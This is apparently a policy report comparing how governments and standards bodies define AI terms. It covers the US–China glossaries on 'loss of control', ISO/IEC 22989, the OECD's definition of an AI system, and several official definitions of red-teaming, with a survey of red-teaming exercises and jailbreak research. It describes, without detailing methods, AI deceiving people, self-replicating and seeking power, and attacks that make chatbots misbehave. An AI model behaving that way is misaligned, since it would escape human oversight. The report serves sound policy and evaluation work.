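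This method works well for a reader who has met a word in one document and suspects it means something else in another. The separate legal column usefully keeps a statute's meaning apart from an engineer's. But more than half of the terms have only one definition, and when a term has several, the method has no step for marking which are equivalent and which conflict. It also sorts meanings by source, so it can't show what a particular government means by a term unless that government wrote one of the sources.

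### The US–China glossaries

The hardest test of the side-by-side format involves the United States and China, which would struggle to write a joint list. The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing have held talks on AI and national security since 2019. These are "Track II" talks, meaning the participants are experts who don't speak for their governments, although the Chinese group working on the glossary includes two retired senior colonels and two professors from a military university.

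Both sides wrote parallel glossaries so that each would know exactly what the other meant. Brookings (2024) released the American one on 30 August 2024. The Chinese one, Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), has 26 entries under the same five headings, from weapons to the relationship between humans and machines. The US experts took much of their wording from government publications, particularly the Defense Department's, but offered none of it as official.

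Most of the first list is military vocabulary, but a few entries bear directly on testing. For "reliable", Brookings used a Defense Department principle that AI should have well-defined uses and be tested within them throughout its life. Tsinghua CISS defined reliability as working as intended "under various conditions", with some resistance to malicious attacks and a fallback for severe problems. A tester using the Brookings definition could call a system reliable without trying anything outside its defined uses, while one using the Tsinghua definition would also have to attack the system and make it fail.

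The entries on autonomous weapons differ more. The US definition covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, even if an operator can override it. The Chinese experts quoted their government's position, which divides autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. An unacceptable weapon has at least five characteristics, one of which is that nobody can stop it after activation. A missile that can select and engage targets on its own but can also be recalled is therefore autonomous under the US definition, but is not among the weapons China proposed to prohibit. If the two governments signed a ban on "autonomous weapons" without comparing their definitions, each could think the ban covered different weapons.

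The experts turned to AI risk at a meeting in Munich in February 2025. According to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025), they proposed 20 terms and each side defined nine of them. Brookings added nine terms to its glossary in March, including "strategic stability" and "existential risk". It defined existential risk numerically, for example as an event that would permanently harm at least 20% of the world's population. The source for this definition is a book on American defence planning in the 1960s.

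Brookings then added only one more term, on 20 January 2026. It was presumably "loss of control", since the Chinese entry for that term is dated three weeks earlier.

### Two meanings of "loss of control"

The American definition describes loss of control as a context in which "humans are unable to direct or oversee an AI system", and gives deception, self-improvement and self-replication as possible causes. Under the Chinese definition, in Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), either the system "fails to operate in accordance with human-intended objectives" or humans can't exercise effective oversight and intervention. One of the two types listed in the Chinese entry is the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons to terrorists.

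The definitions give different answers in two of these four cases:

| Case | US definition | Chinese definition |
|---|---|---|
| A system pursues the wrong goal, and its operators notice and stop it | No loss of control | Loss of control |
| A system pursues the right goal, but nobody can stop it | Loss of control | Loss of control |
| A system pursues the wrong goal, and nobody can stop it | Loss of control | Loss of control |
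| A terrorist gets weapons advice from a chatbot that its operators can monitor and shut down | No loss of control | Loss of control |

The first case is arguable, because a system that keeps pursuing the wrong goal might count as one that people can't "direct". The last case is clearer, because the chatbot does what its user wants, and Americans would normally call that misuse.

This would matter if the two governments agreed to test models for loss of control. US testers might check whether a model deceives people or copies itself. Chinese testers might check for these too, because the Chinese framework quoted in the entry describes an AI that replicates itself and seeks power. But they would also have reason to check what the model knows about weapons, so a model could pass one country's tests and fail the other's. A merged definition might well have read "humans lose effective control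 of an AI system", which would have hidden this difference.

The format can't make either definition authoritative, though. Li Qiang, the military-law scholar who wrote the Chinese entry, said that Chinese literature had no established definition for AI, and put one together partly from that framework. Li also suggested borrowing two tests from international law. A state has "overall control" of an armed group if it supports the group and helps to organise or plan its military actions, but "effective control" of a particular act requires proof that the state ordered it. By analogy, a company could have overall control of an AI agent but not effective control of something the agent did unasked. The American definition doesn't make this distinction.

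Even a bilingual entry needs careful reading. The English version of the passage on weapons warns of what may happen "without insufficient management", while the Chinese text means "without effective management".

*Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two institutions had held 14 rounds of talks by June 2026. In May, the two countries' leaders had agreed to start an official dialogue on AI. Sun proposes extending the existing understanding that humans must control nuclear weapons to other strategic systems, and suggests that unofficial talks could begin by identifying those systems. The glossaries would be a natural starting point, but the officials may prefer their own definitions.

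### Forty-five pairs

Mapping has an advantage where words have legal force. Consumer groups worried that the EU–US list would pre-empt legislators and courts, but a crosswalk hardly raises that problem because it leaves every definition unchanged. It can also include contested terms. The EU–US experts left "risk" undefined while legislators were working on it, but they could have listed both sides' current wording and updated it later.

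Mapping definitions is not clearly faster than agreeing on shared ones. The Japanese crosswalk, begun in January 2024, took up to four months to compare 18 terms. The EU–US experts published 65 agreed definitions about six months after their roadmap, while Brookings and Tsinghua needed ten months to add one term. Mapping avoids the argument over a final text, but someone still has to find and understand each side's definition.

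A crosswalk also leaves more work to the reader, because a tester deciding what to measure has to choose between two definitions instead of following one agreed definition. This quickly becomes unmanageable with more countries, since every pair needs its own crosswalk. Covering *n* countries takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 crosswalks, so the ten members of the international network of AI institutes would need 45. For a list of 65 terms, that is 2,925 comparisons, and whenever one member changed a definition, someone would have to check nine crosswalks. Such changes do happen, as when Japan updated its business guidelines in November 2024, two months after the second crosswalk.

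Comparing every member's definitions with a single hub reduces the number of tables, so ten members would need only nine. The Japan AI Safety Institute already uses NIST's framework as a hub because other countries also have crosswalks to it. But a reader who compares Japan's terms with Singapore's through NIST loses whatever NIST's text leaves out. Japan's guidelines define accountability as legal and practical responsibility for AI, while Singapore's AI Verify uses the word for management oversight during development. NIST's column in the terminology crosswalk has no definition of accountability, so a reader comparing the two through NIST would not see both meanings side by side.

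The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technology, proposes a more neutral hub in its 2025 report *AI Standards for Global Impact*. The report notes that ISO, NIST, the OECD and others have rich vocabularies that overlap only partly. Translating between them is "slow and error-prone", which makes test results hard to compare across borders. The report suggests mapping the existing terms into "a single, open glossary" and inviting standards bodies to check and refine the result. For the five organisations it names, this would take five mappings, while comparing every pair would take ten.

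The proposal leaves open what the glossary should do when definitions conflict. The glossary could list them all under one heading, as NIST's does, and leave the choice to the reader, or it could pick one as the reference and describe how the others differ from it. The second option would be far more useful to testers, but the standards bodies would have to agree on whose definition to use as the reference.

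## Settling definitions in standing bodies: ISO/IEC and the OECD

If a glossary is to have one reference definition per term, someone has to choose it, and two governments comparing their texts can't choose for everyone else. Permanent international bodies have procedures for choosing one. ISO/IEC puts draft wording to a vote of national standards bodies, and the OECD asks its member governments to agree.

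### How a definition becomes an international standard

ISO and IEC develop their AI standards through Subcommittee 42 (SC 42) of their joint committee on information technology. Under ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2024* (2024), it is also responsible for guiding other ISO and IEC committees that work on AI applications, so its vocabulary tends to spread. Its working group WG 1 drafts the terminology.

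The members of SC 42 are national standards bodies, which aren't necessarily part of their governments. The UK's input to ISO/IEC 22989 came through a technical committee called ART/1, according to the foreword of the British edition, BSI's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022). Committees of this kind can include companies, universities and government officials. Governments therefore agree only indirectly to the definitions SC 42 settles on.

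ISO's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Using Machine Learning (ML) — Amendment 2*, the web page of a sister project, lists the numbered stages a project moves through. After a proposal (stage 10), a working group prepares a draft (20) and the committee discusses it (30). National bodies then vote on it in an enquiry (40), which usually lasts 12 weeks. Final approval (50) and publication (60) follow, and the committee later reviews the text.

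Under the ISO/IEC rules, a draft passes the enquiry if at least two-thirds of the votes from the committee's participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions don't count. Suppose the only votes come from 30 participating members. If 21 vote in favour and 9 against, the draft fails because 30% of the votes are against it, even though 70% are in favour. If 23 vote in favour and 7 against, it passes.

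A country can therefore lose a vote on a definition and still end up with it in its national catalogue. The committee also overrides objections at other points. *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) records a decision by ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 to open a ballot on a proposed standard about the quality of generative AI output, over objections from Australia, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. By contrast, either the EU or the US could have kept a term off the EU–US list by refusing to agree.

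The 2022 text spread quickly across Europe. The European standards bodies approved it on 26 June 2023. Under the European edition, the national standards bodies of 34 countries, including the UK and Türkiye, had until December to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting national standard. Adoption doesn't make the definitions law. According to BSI's edition, compliance with a British standard "cannot confer immunity from legal obligations".

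### What the 2022 text defines

The terms in ISO/IEC 22989 that matter most to testers are short and general:

| Term | Definition, in brief |
|---|---|
| AI system | An engineered system that produces outputs such as forecasts or decisions for objectives that humans have defined |
| Model | A physical, mathematical or other logical representation of something, such as a process or data |
| Performance | A measurable result, which may be quantitative or qualitative |
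| Test data, or evaluation data | Data for assessing the performance of a final model |
| Validation data, or development data | Data for comparing the performance of candidate models |

The standard also defines verification and validation, in a separate group of terms about trustworthiness. This distinguishes the two senses of "validation" that the EU–US list did not explain.

It has an entry for "evaluation data" but none for "evaluation", so testers cannot use it to decide what counts as an evaluation. It also does not define "benchmark", "red-teaming", "frontier model" or "systemic risk".

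Even the entry for test data is harder to apply now than it was in 2022. According to a note to the entry, test data doesn't overlap with training data. A team that builds a small model can ensure this by splitting its own dataset. But suppose a government institute tests a chatbot on 100 published exam questions, 30 of which were on web pages in the training data. Only the other 70 are test data under the note, and the institute can't tell which 70 unless the developer reveals what it trained on.

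Evaluation terms do appear elsewhere in SC 42's work. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025) has its own clause of terms, and separate work covers red-teaming. In ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions from the 13th SC 42 Plenary* (2024), the scope of a planned standard on language systems describes evaluation as "measuring the quality of a system's results to assess its functional suitability". Unlike the EU–US definition, this description doesn't include specified criteria, though "suitability" may imply them.

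When ISO/IEC spreads terms over many documents, its own definitions can conflict. *What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix?*, an online collection of definitions, quotes two technical reports from 2020 that define "bias" differently. One defines it as favouritism towards some things, people or groups, and the other as a measure of the distance between a model's prediction and "a desired fair prediction". Under the first definition, a reviewer could call a hiring program biased after reading how it treats applicants, but under the second, the reviewer would first have to decide what the fair prediction was and then calculate the program's distance from it.

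To deal with this, SC 42 asked WG 1 in October 2024 to recommend how to coordinate terminology, and its committee manager was to consider terminology training for the people who edit its standards. SC 42 also told WG 1 to plan an internal review of the 2022 text 18 months before the formal review due in 2027.

### Tracing "foundation model" through the draft amendment

The 2022 vocabulary barely covers generative AI. Draft Amendment 1, which ISO/IEC (2025) put to a vote from 25 August to 17 November 2025, would add 17 entries, including "prompt", "token" and "large language model", but none about testing.

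The draft defines a foundation model as an AI model that "can be used for or readily adapted to a wide range of tasks", within one domain or several. Like most entries, this one builds on others. The drafters put a clause number after each word that has its own entry, and readers can replace the word with its definition:

1. A foundation model is an AI model with a wide range of possible tasks.
2. An AI model is a model "used in an AI system".
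3. A model is a representation of something, such as a process or data.
4. An AI system is an engineered system that produces outputs for human-defined objectives.

In full, a foundation model is a representation of something, used in an engineered system that produces outputs for human-defined objectives. The model is suited to a wide range of tasks or can easily be adapted to them.

This shows a problem that isn't visible in the short version. If a developer trains a model and gives the file to a government institute before building a product with it, the file isn't yet "used in an AI system". On a literal reading, it is therefore neither an AI model nor a foundation model. The drafters surely didn't intend that, and the institute would create a simple system as soon as it ran the model, but the wording "intended for use in an AI system" would have avoided the question.

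Building definitions this way keeps a vocabulary consistent, because an editor who improves one entry improves every entry that depends on it. If ISO/IEC dropped "human-defined" from its definition of an AI system, the meaning of "foundation model" would change without anyone touching that entry. Mistakes travel along the same links. A note in the draft explains that developers typically build foundation models with supervised or self-supervised learning, but the clause number after "self-supervised machine learning" leads to the entry for large language models. (This is easy to correct before publication.)

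A definition copied from another standard doesn't change automatically when the source is revised. ISO/IEC 22989 takes its entries for "automatic" and "inference", with small changes, from the 2015 edition of ISO/IEC 2382, a general computing vocabulary. In November 2025, SC 42's parent committee, JTC 1, approved a revision that will split that vocabulary into 22 parts (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2025). SC 42 will have to edit its entries to adopt any new wording.

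The definition of a foundation model sets no minimum for capability or training compute. "Wide range" and "readily" leave room for judgement, and the entry for large language models requires only "a large number of parameters". BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, would probably qualify, since developers adapted it to tasks from answering questions to sorting documents. So would the most capable models of 2026. This breadth helps the definition last, but a government couldn't use the definition to pick out the few models that most need testing. Legislators have turned to training compute for that purpose.

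The phrase about domains also makes the draft differ from EU law. A model that works only with proteins might predict their shapes, suggest new proteins and estimate the effects of mutations. That is arguably a wide range of tasks in one domain, so the model could be a foundation model under the draft. But it may well lack the "significant generality" that the AI Act requires of general-purpose AI models.

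### From a pending term to a standard

The EU–US experts listed both "foundation models" and "generative AI" as pending terms in May 2023. Counting from then gives a rough measure of how long policymakers have to wait for a standard definition:

| Date | Event | Months since May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Implied start of ISO/IEC's 36-month schedule | 5 |
| August 2025 | Vote opens on the draft definition | 27 |
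| October 2026 | SC 42's target for publication | 41 |
| March 2027 | Publication date in the European record | 46 |

The full delay will be almost four years if the European date holds. Counting from August 2021, when Stanford researchers introduced the term "foundation model", would add 21 months.

This has more to do with a long schedule than with missed deadlines. SC 42's target date for the committee stage was 26 October 2025, and the draft had already reached the later enquiry stage by August. In May 2026, a Serbian standards catalogue carried ISO/IEC's project record, which still gave the close of voting in November 2025 as the latest step. The European record for the same draft lists 17 March 2027 for publication, nearly five months after SC 42's publication target.

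While the draft was in preparation, the EU's legislators chose the term "general-purpose AI model" for the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. The standard definition of "foundation model" will therefore be published after the EU's main AI law has adopted a different term.

ISO/IEC registered a second amendment on 26 October 2025, while national bodies were still voting on the first. The German standards body DIN lists WG 1 as the group responsible, and a separate DIN entry shows that European work on it began that December. The project records don't state its scope, so outsiders can't tell which terms it will add or change. On 27 October, ISO also registered a second amendment to its machine-learning framework. SC 42 had set identical target dates for the first amendments to the two standards, so the second amendments may also be coordinated.

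### The conflict over "risk"

A standard definition that contradicts the law is a bigger problem than slow drafting. ISO defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and ISO/IEC 22989 follows that usage. According to the notes reproduced in ERA's *Risk*, a glossary entry from the EU's railway agency, an effect is a deviation from what someone expected and may be positive or negative. Under this definition, a company that might sell twice as many products as planned faces a risk. The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with the severity of that harm, so unexpectedly good sales don't count as a risk.

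Suppose an employer uses a program to screen 100,000 job applications a year, and the program wrongly rejects 2,000 qualified people because of career gaps caused by disability. Few of them find out, so the employer expects ten successful claims a year at €20,000 each, or €200,000 in total. Because the employer's objective is to keep such costs below €500,000, the program passes a risk assessment based on that objective.

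An assessor using the AI Act's definition would start with the applicants, including those who never complain. Each has a 2% risk of losing a fair chance at a job through discrimination, which is a serious harm. If the assessor had set a hypothetical limit of 0.5% for harm of that severity, the same program would fail. The Act itself doesn't set a limit.

Conversely, a program that treats every applicant fairly might cost so much to run that it endangers the employer's budget. That is a risk to the employer's objectives but not a risk of harm to applicants.

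An employer using the ISO definition could adopt "reject no qualified applicant because of a disability" as an objective, and both assessments would then cover the same 2,000 people. The crucial difference for a regulator is that the ISO definition lets the organisation choose its objectives, whereas the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to address risks to health, safety and fundamental rights whether or not they share those aims.

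The same conflict exists within ISO. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which covers safety in product standards, defines risk in almost the same words as the AI Act. The EU's legislators chose the vocabulary of product safety, while SC 42 took its definition from the management of organisations. Either choice makes sense in its own field. In its risk management vocabulary, ISO (2022) recommends its definitions for "risks faced by organizations" and accepts that a discipline may need to replace them with its own terms.

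The European Commission's Joint Research Centre noted that existing international standards on AI risk focus on an organisation's objectives, while the EU AI Act is about harm to people. The European committee on AI standards, CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, has therefore been drafting its own risk management standard for the Act, prEN 18228, instead of relying on the ISO/IEC guidance. It left the European edition of ISO/IEC 22989 in place.

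This avoids a dispute over the international text and lets the new standard follow the law. But "risk" can then have different meanings in two European AI standards. A company that follows both will have to check which definition applies before it reuses a risk assessment, and a regulator won't learn much from the words "acceptable risk" on the cover.

### The OECD's definition of an AI system

In 2019, the OECD defined an AI system as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for "human-defined objectives". Its member governments agreed on a new version in November 2023. The new version covers any machine-based system that has explicit or implicit objectives and infers from its input how to produce outputs that can affect physical or virtual surroundings. A second sentence adds that systems differ in how autonomous they are and how much they adapt after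 deployment.

The changes fit modern models better. Nobody writes down every objective of a chatbot, which picks up much of its behaviour from training data, so "human-defined" was a poor description. The OECD also added "content" to its examples of outputs, which covers text and images. ISO/IEC had already done so in 2022, but it kept the human-defined objectives:

| | OECD 2019 | ISO/IEC 2022 | OECD 2023 | AI Act 2024 |
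|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives | Human-defined | Human-defined | Explicit or implicit | Explicit or implicit |
| Must infer how to generate outputs | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| "Content" among the outputs | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Independence from humans | Varying autonomy | Varying automation, in a note | Varying autonomy | Varying autonomy |
| Adapting after deployment | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Varies | Possible |

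The requirement to infer makes the biggest practical difference. An ordinary thermostat arguably meets the ISO/IEC definition, because it is an engineered system that decides when to switch on the heating, and a person sets its objective. On a natural reading, it falls outside the OECD's 2023 definition, because it follows a rule its designer fixed in advance and doesn't infer anything in the usual sense.

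ISO/IEC also chose "automation" over "autonomy", which its vocabulary reserves for a system that can change its own goal or intended domain of use without outside control. A driverless taxi that chooses its route but always goes where the passenger asks would not be autonomous under this definition. In the AI Act, EU legislators used "autonomy" to mean only some independence from human involvement, which the taxi clearly has. A European reader who looked up the Act's term in the European edition of ISO/IEC 22989 would find the wrong definition.

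### Where the OECD's wording went

The EU reached political agreement on the AI Act in December 2023, a month after the OECD revised its definition, and the final Act uses the new definition nearly word for word. The EU and the US adopted it in their second edition in April 2024. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which the EU, the UK and the US signed that September, also uses it with tiny changes. Colorado's 2024 AI law uses it too, except for the sentence on autonomy and adaptation.

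The older version has also lasted. The US Congress put wording close to the 2019 definition into the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, and NIST combined the OECD and ISO/IEC definitions for its AI Risk Management Framework. American federal law and some state laws are therefore based on different editions of the same definition.

The remaining differences lie mostly in interpretation. The AI Act moves autonomy into the main definition, as something a system is "designed to operate with". The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 conclude that a system with no independence from humans falls outside the Act. They also exclude some older techniques, such as those used in a chess program that searches through possible moves and scores each position by fixed rules. The OECD's wording could easily cover that program, because it works out its move from the board. Only the Commission's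 reading affects what companies in the EU must do.

### Why it travelled further

Timing probably helped most, because EU legislators needed a definition within weeks and the OECD supplied one that their international partners had just accepted. Influence also ran the other way. The European Parliament had used "explicit or implicit objectives" in its draft in June 2023, five months before the phrase appeared in the OECD's text. Most EU member states belong to the OECD, and the European Commission takes part in its work, so some of the governments that approved the OECD definition were negotiating the AI Act at the same time.

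The format also helped. A legislator can copy the OECD's definition into a bill on its own, while the draft ISO/IEC definition of a foundation model can't be understood without three other entries. Price is a weaker explanation, since ISO offers the 2022 vocabulary for free and SC 42 has asked for Amendment 1 to be free as well.

ISO/IEC and the OECD also work together. An annex to ISO/IEC 22989 maps its stages of an AI system's life cycle to the OECD's. In April 2024, SC 42 supported an OECD nominee as editor of a proposed second part of the standard, on healthcare. But their latest definitions of an AI system still differ, because the OECD could revise one paragraph while ISO/IEC was partway through a three-year amendment that did not change its own definition.

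A later OECD definition gives some support to the timing explanation. In May 2024 the OECD defined an "AI incident", one of the terms the EU–US experts had left pending. This definition was just as easy to copy, but the European Parliament had voted on the final AI Act two months earlier. The Act has its own definition of a "serious incident", which covers similar kinds of harm in different words.

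## Checking a definition against cases: red-teaming

Two definitions that look alike can cover different things. One way to check is to ask whether each of a few real activities falls under each definition, then find the phrase responsible wherever the answers differ. Red-teaming suits this test because several governments have defined it in similar-sounding words, and because a company can cite it to a regulator as proof that it checked its model.

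### From war games to chatbots

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red teaming" to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Defense Department set up formal red teams, and the army began to train officers to challenge their colleagues' assumptions. A red team of this kind can read a plan and explain how an enemy would defeat it, without having to attack anything.

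Computer security adopted the idea in the 1980s, when the US National Security Agency had independent evaluators act as attackers against classified systems. Cybersecurity red teams now test whole organisations, including door locks and how readily staff trust strangers.

AI developers borrowed the term "red-teaming" from the military and the security field. According to Majumdar and colleagues, when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, few people in AI knew the term unless they had worked in one of those fields. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time, where participants attacked chatbots by typing prompts. *What Does AI Red Teaming Actually Mean*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that events like this made red-teaming look like a matter of prompts. Prompting is closer to stress-testing software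 than to traditional cyber red-teaming, and this view of red-teaming leaves out AI systems that aren't language models.

Majumdar and colleagues think AI developers lost the most useful part of red-teaming. They want red teams to start before anyone builds a system, by asking whether the problem needs AI, and to continue through seven stages until the system is retired. Their approach is faithful to the military tradition, but it covers so much of ordinary good management that a regulator would struggle to tell whether a company had red-teamed its system.

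### The official definitions

The first edition of the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's list had a separate entry for "red-team". The EU column described a practice in which an independent group "challenges an organisation to improve its effectiveness" by taking an adversary's point of view. The US column described a group of people authorized to imitate an attack on an enterprise's security. The experts combined the first sentence of the US definition with the last sentence of the EU one. As a result, the statement that "it" is often used to find and address security vulnerabilities now refers to a group of people, when it originally referred to the practice.

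The merger dropped the word "independent" and the broader aim of making an organisation more effective, which left only the cybersecurity sense. Neither column mentioned AI. According to the list's introduction, all its terms apply only in the context of AI, but readers still have to guess whether a chatbot's insults count as a flaw in its owner's "security posture".

Five months later, President Biden's executive order on AI defined red-teaming as an activity instead of a group: "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". The flaws could include harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour and risks from misuse. Under the definition, the testing was "often" done in a controlled environment and in collaboration with developers, and "most often" by dedicated red teams using adversarial methods. These qualifiers meant that testing could lack all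 of these features and still count as red-teaming. The order also required federal agencies to write guidelines for such tests and developers of the most powerful models to report their results to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The order is no longer in force, but NIST's online security glossary still defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* with the first sentence of the order's definition. NIST (2025) gave a slightly different version in a March report on attacks against machine learning. This version leaves out discriminatory outputs, dedicated teams and help from developers, and describes the testing as "often adopting adversarial methods". A discriminatory output could still count as "undesirable" behaviour, but the reader has to decide that.

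The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American computer networks, puts more emphasis on who does the testing. CISA's *AI Red Teaming* defines the term as "the third-party safety and security evaluation of AI systems" and treats it as part of TEVV. Read literally, this excludes testing by a developer's own red team.

The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) has the most developed definition. It defines red-teaming as a way to check, from an attacker's point of view, whether an organisation's countermeasures and its arrangements for responding to attacks work. The organisation's own red team or a third party can do this by hand, with automated tools or with AI agents. They should test the whole system, since a company may connect a well-tested language model to software that nobody has tested. A weakness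 counts even if it causes no direct harm, because an attacker might use it to carry out a further attack. The guide's 15 steps end with a report, an improvement plan and a follow-up.

| Definition | Who acts | What they attack | What counts as a flaw | What must follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council, 2023 | An authorised group of people | An enterprise's security | Security vulnerabilities | Nothing specified |
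| US executive order, 2023 | Most often a dedicated red team | An AI system | Harmful or discriminatory outputs, undesirable behaviour, limitations, misuse risks | Nothing in the definition, but a duty to report elsewhere in the order |
| NIST, March 2025 | Anyone | An AI system | Undesirable or unforeseen behaviour, misuse risks | Nothing specified |
| CISA | A third party | An AI system | Safety or security problems | Nothing specified |
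| Japan AI Safety Institute, 2025 | The organisation's red team or a third party | The whole AI system | Weak or missing countermeasures, even if harmless on their own | Fixes, a report and a follow-up (as guidance) |

The EU's own rules use the word more loosely. The AI Act requires "adversarial testing" of the most capable general-purpose models, and an annex gives red-teaming, internal or external, as an example. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary text from July 2025 that helps developers comply with the Act, lists red-teaming as one way to evaluate a model, separate from question-and-answer sets and studies of how much a model helps people.

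ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7* (2025) is a project, registered in April 2025, to write an international technical specification for red-teaming. Its scope includes definitions, methods and procedures for reporting findings. It applies to all types of AI systems, which would address CSET's complaint about language models. SC 42 is sharing the drafting with SC 7, the subcommittee for software engineering, according to DIN's project record, *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

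Other standards will depend on the result. ISO/IEC's *Quality assessment of prompt-based text-to-text systems that utilize generative AI*, which Singapore proposed and which is planned as Part 8 of the same series, builds on Part 7 and treats red-teaming as one method of assessing quality, including safety. SmartCitiesWorld's *Singapore puts forward standard for testing genAI systems* described red-teaming as ethical hackers simulating cyberattacks, an odd fit for a standard about the quality of a chatbot's text. If Part 7 used that narrow sense, Part 8 would have to redefine the word or use another one.

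### Five activities

The table below applies the definitions to five activities. Each row lists who runs the activity, because some answers depend on who does. The 2023 order and NIST's March 2025 version share a column because they lead to the same answers despite their different wording.

| Activity | EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council | 2023 order and NIST | CISA | Japan AI Safety Institute |
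|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside experts spend a month trying to make a chatbot break its rules | Only for security flaws | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A developer's staff run a program that writes hostile prompts and revises them | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| A government institute puts the same 500 harmful questions to every model | No | Arguably | Yes | Doubtful |
| A university compares how well novices do a risky task with and without a model | No | Arguably | Yes | No |
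| A non-profit invites the public to compete at making chatbots misbehave | Only for security flaws | Yes | Yes | Yes |

No row has the same answer in every column. Expert probing and the public contest come closest. Both would get a plain "yes" in every column if the EU–US entry covered flaws other than security holes.

The automated program doesn't meet the EU–US definition because a program isn't a group of people. Its operators are a group of people, but they would also have to be attacking an enterprise's security. The program doesn't meet CISA's definition either, but that is because the developer runs it. If the developer paid a contractor to run the same program on the same model, it would meet CISA's definition, even if every prompt and result stayed the same.

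The fixed set of 500 questions fits the broad American definition, because asking them is a structured effort and a harmful answer is a flaw. The definition doesn't require adversarial methods, saying only that testers "often" use them. Japan's definition is harder to satisfy. The questions do check one countermeasure, the model's refusals, but asking a harmful question outright and then moving on to the next isn't much of an attack. The Japanese guide also warns that standard evaluation tools can't confirm on their own that countermeasures are adequate.

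The novice study is even further from the usual meaning of red-teaming. Suppose 20 of 50 novices complete the task with the model's help and 10 of 50 complete it without. The researchers have learned something important about misuse, and the American definitions include "potential risks associated with the misuse of the system". But nobody attacked the model, and the result could be the same if it had no safeguards. The EU's Code of Practice has no column because it gives examples rather than a definition, but its list suggests that neither the novice study nor the fixed questions count as red-teaming.

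These differences would matter to a company whose only test was the set of 500 questions, run by its own staff. If a rule required red-teaming before release and used NIST's definition, the company could plausibly claim that it had complied. Under CISA's definition, it would have failed because it used its own staff. Under Japan's, it would have a weak case, and it would also need a plan for fixing whatever it found.

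A sixth case is the review that Majumdar and colleagues want at the start of a project, in which a team argues about whether to build the system at all. It fails every column of the table because there is no system to test yet. The EU experts' original text would probably have covered this review, because that text included challenging an organisation to improve its effectiveness, but the phrase was dropped in the merger.

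*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest that the non-profit Humane Intelligence ran with NIST in autumn 2024. Any adult living in the United States could enter, and 457 people enrolled. They tried to get harmful advice out of a meal planner, factual errors out of a travel adviser and spoilers out of a guide to films and television. A spoiler is "undesirable" behaviour in a film guide, so it counts as a flaw under the American definitions, but few people would call it a security vulnerability.

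The organisers picked the team for a later exercise from the 30 highest scorers. They ran another exercise with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority on bias in nine countries and languages. Kennedy and colleagues argue that outsiders notice harms that a developer's own categories miss. That is plausible, particularly for languages the developer's staff don't speak. But the paper doesn't report how many flaws each exercise found, so it can't show whether several hundred volunteers do better than a few specialists.

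### What people called red-teaming by 2024

Red-teaming practice varied at least as much as the definitions. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reviewed six publicly documented exercises, 104 research papers, and comments that NIST collected for its work under the 2023 order. The exercises covered Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the models at DEF CON.

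The study found that red-teaming exercises differed in their purpose, what they tested, their setting (the people, resources and methods) and the decisions that followed. Some teams looked for a specific danger, such as a risk to national security, while others looked for anything "harmful". Crowdworkers and conference visitors had about 30 to 50 minutes per task, while two of the companies reported six or seven months of red-teaming before release. People with little time tended to look for the problems that were easiest to trigger, so the harder risks could go untested.

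Three of the six exercises led to published examples of harmful behaviour, and one of those came with a full dataset of 38,961 attacks. None of the reports gave the complete cost. All six exercises revealed problems, and none led the developer to hold back the model.

The papers varied too. Feffer and colleagues sorted them by method:

| Method | Papers |
|---|---|
| People write and judge the prompts | 20 |
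| People and AI models share the work | 42 |
| A program keeps changing a prompt until the model fails | 14 |
| Testers target a particular part of the model or its training | 28 |

Only the first row clearly fits a definition that requires a group of people. But the count probably overstates how loosely researchers used the term "red-teaming". Feffer and colleagues included "jailbreak", which means getting round a model's safeguards, in their search terms because the techniques in that literature were "similar in spirit" to red-teaming. Some of the 104 papers may therefore never have claimed to be about red-teaming. The six exercises are better evidence of how the term was used, because people did describe them as red-teaming. Even among these, some early work was closer to open-ended experimentation with what a model could do.

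The survey also sorted the papers by type of risk. Of these, 69 dealt with harms that people disagree about, such as hate speech, 19 with harms that everyone would reject, such as leaking private data, and 14 with both. Two left the definition of harm to be worked out during the testing. Feffer and colleagues concluded that researchers were spending too much effort on disputed harms. The figures don't quite support that, because the disputed group includes instructions for building a bomb, and a disputed topic can still deserve a lot of testing.

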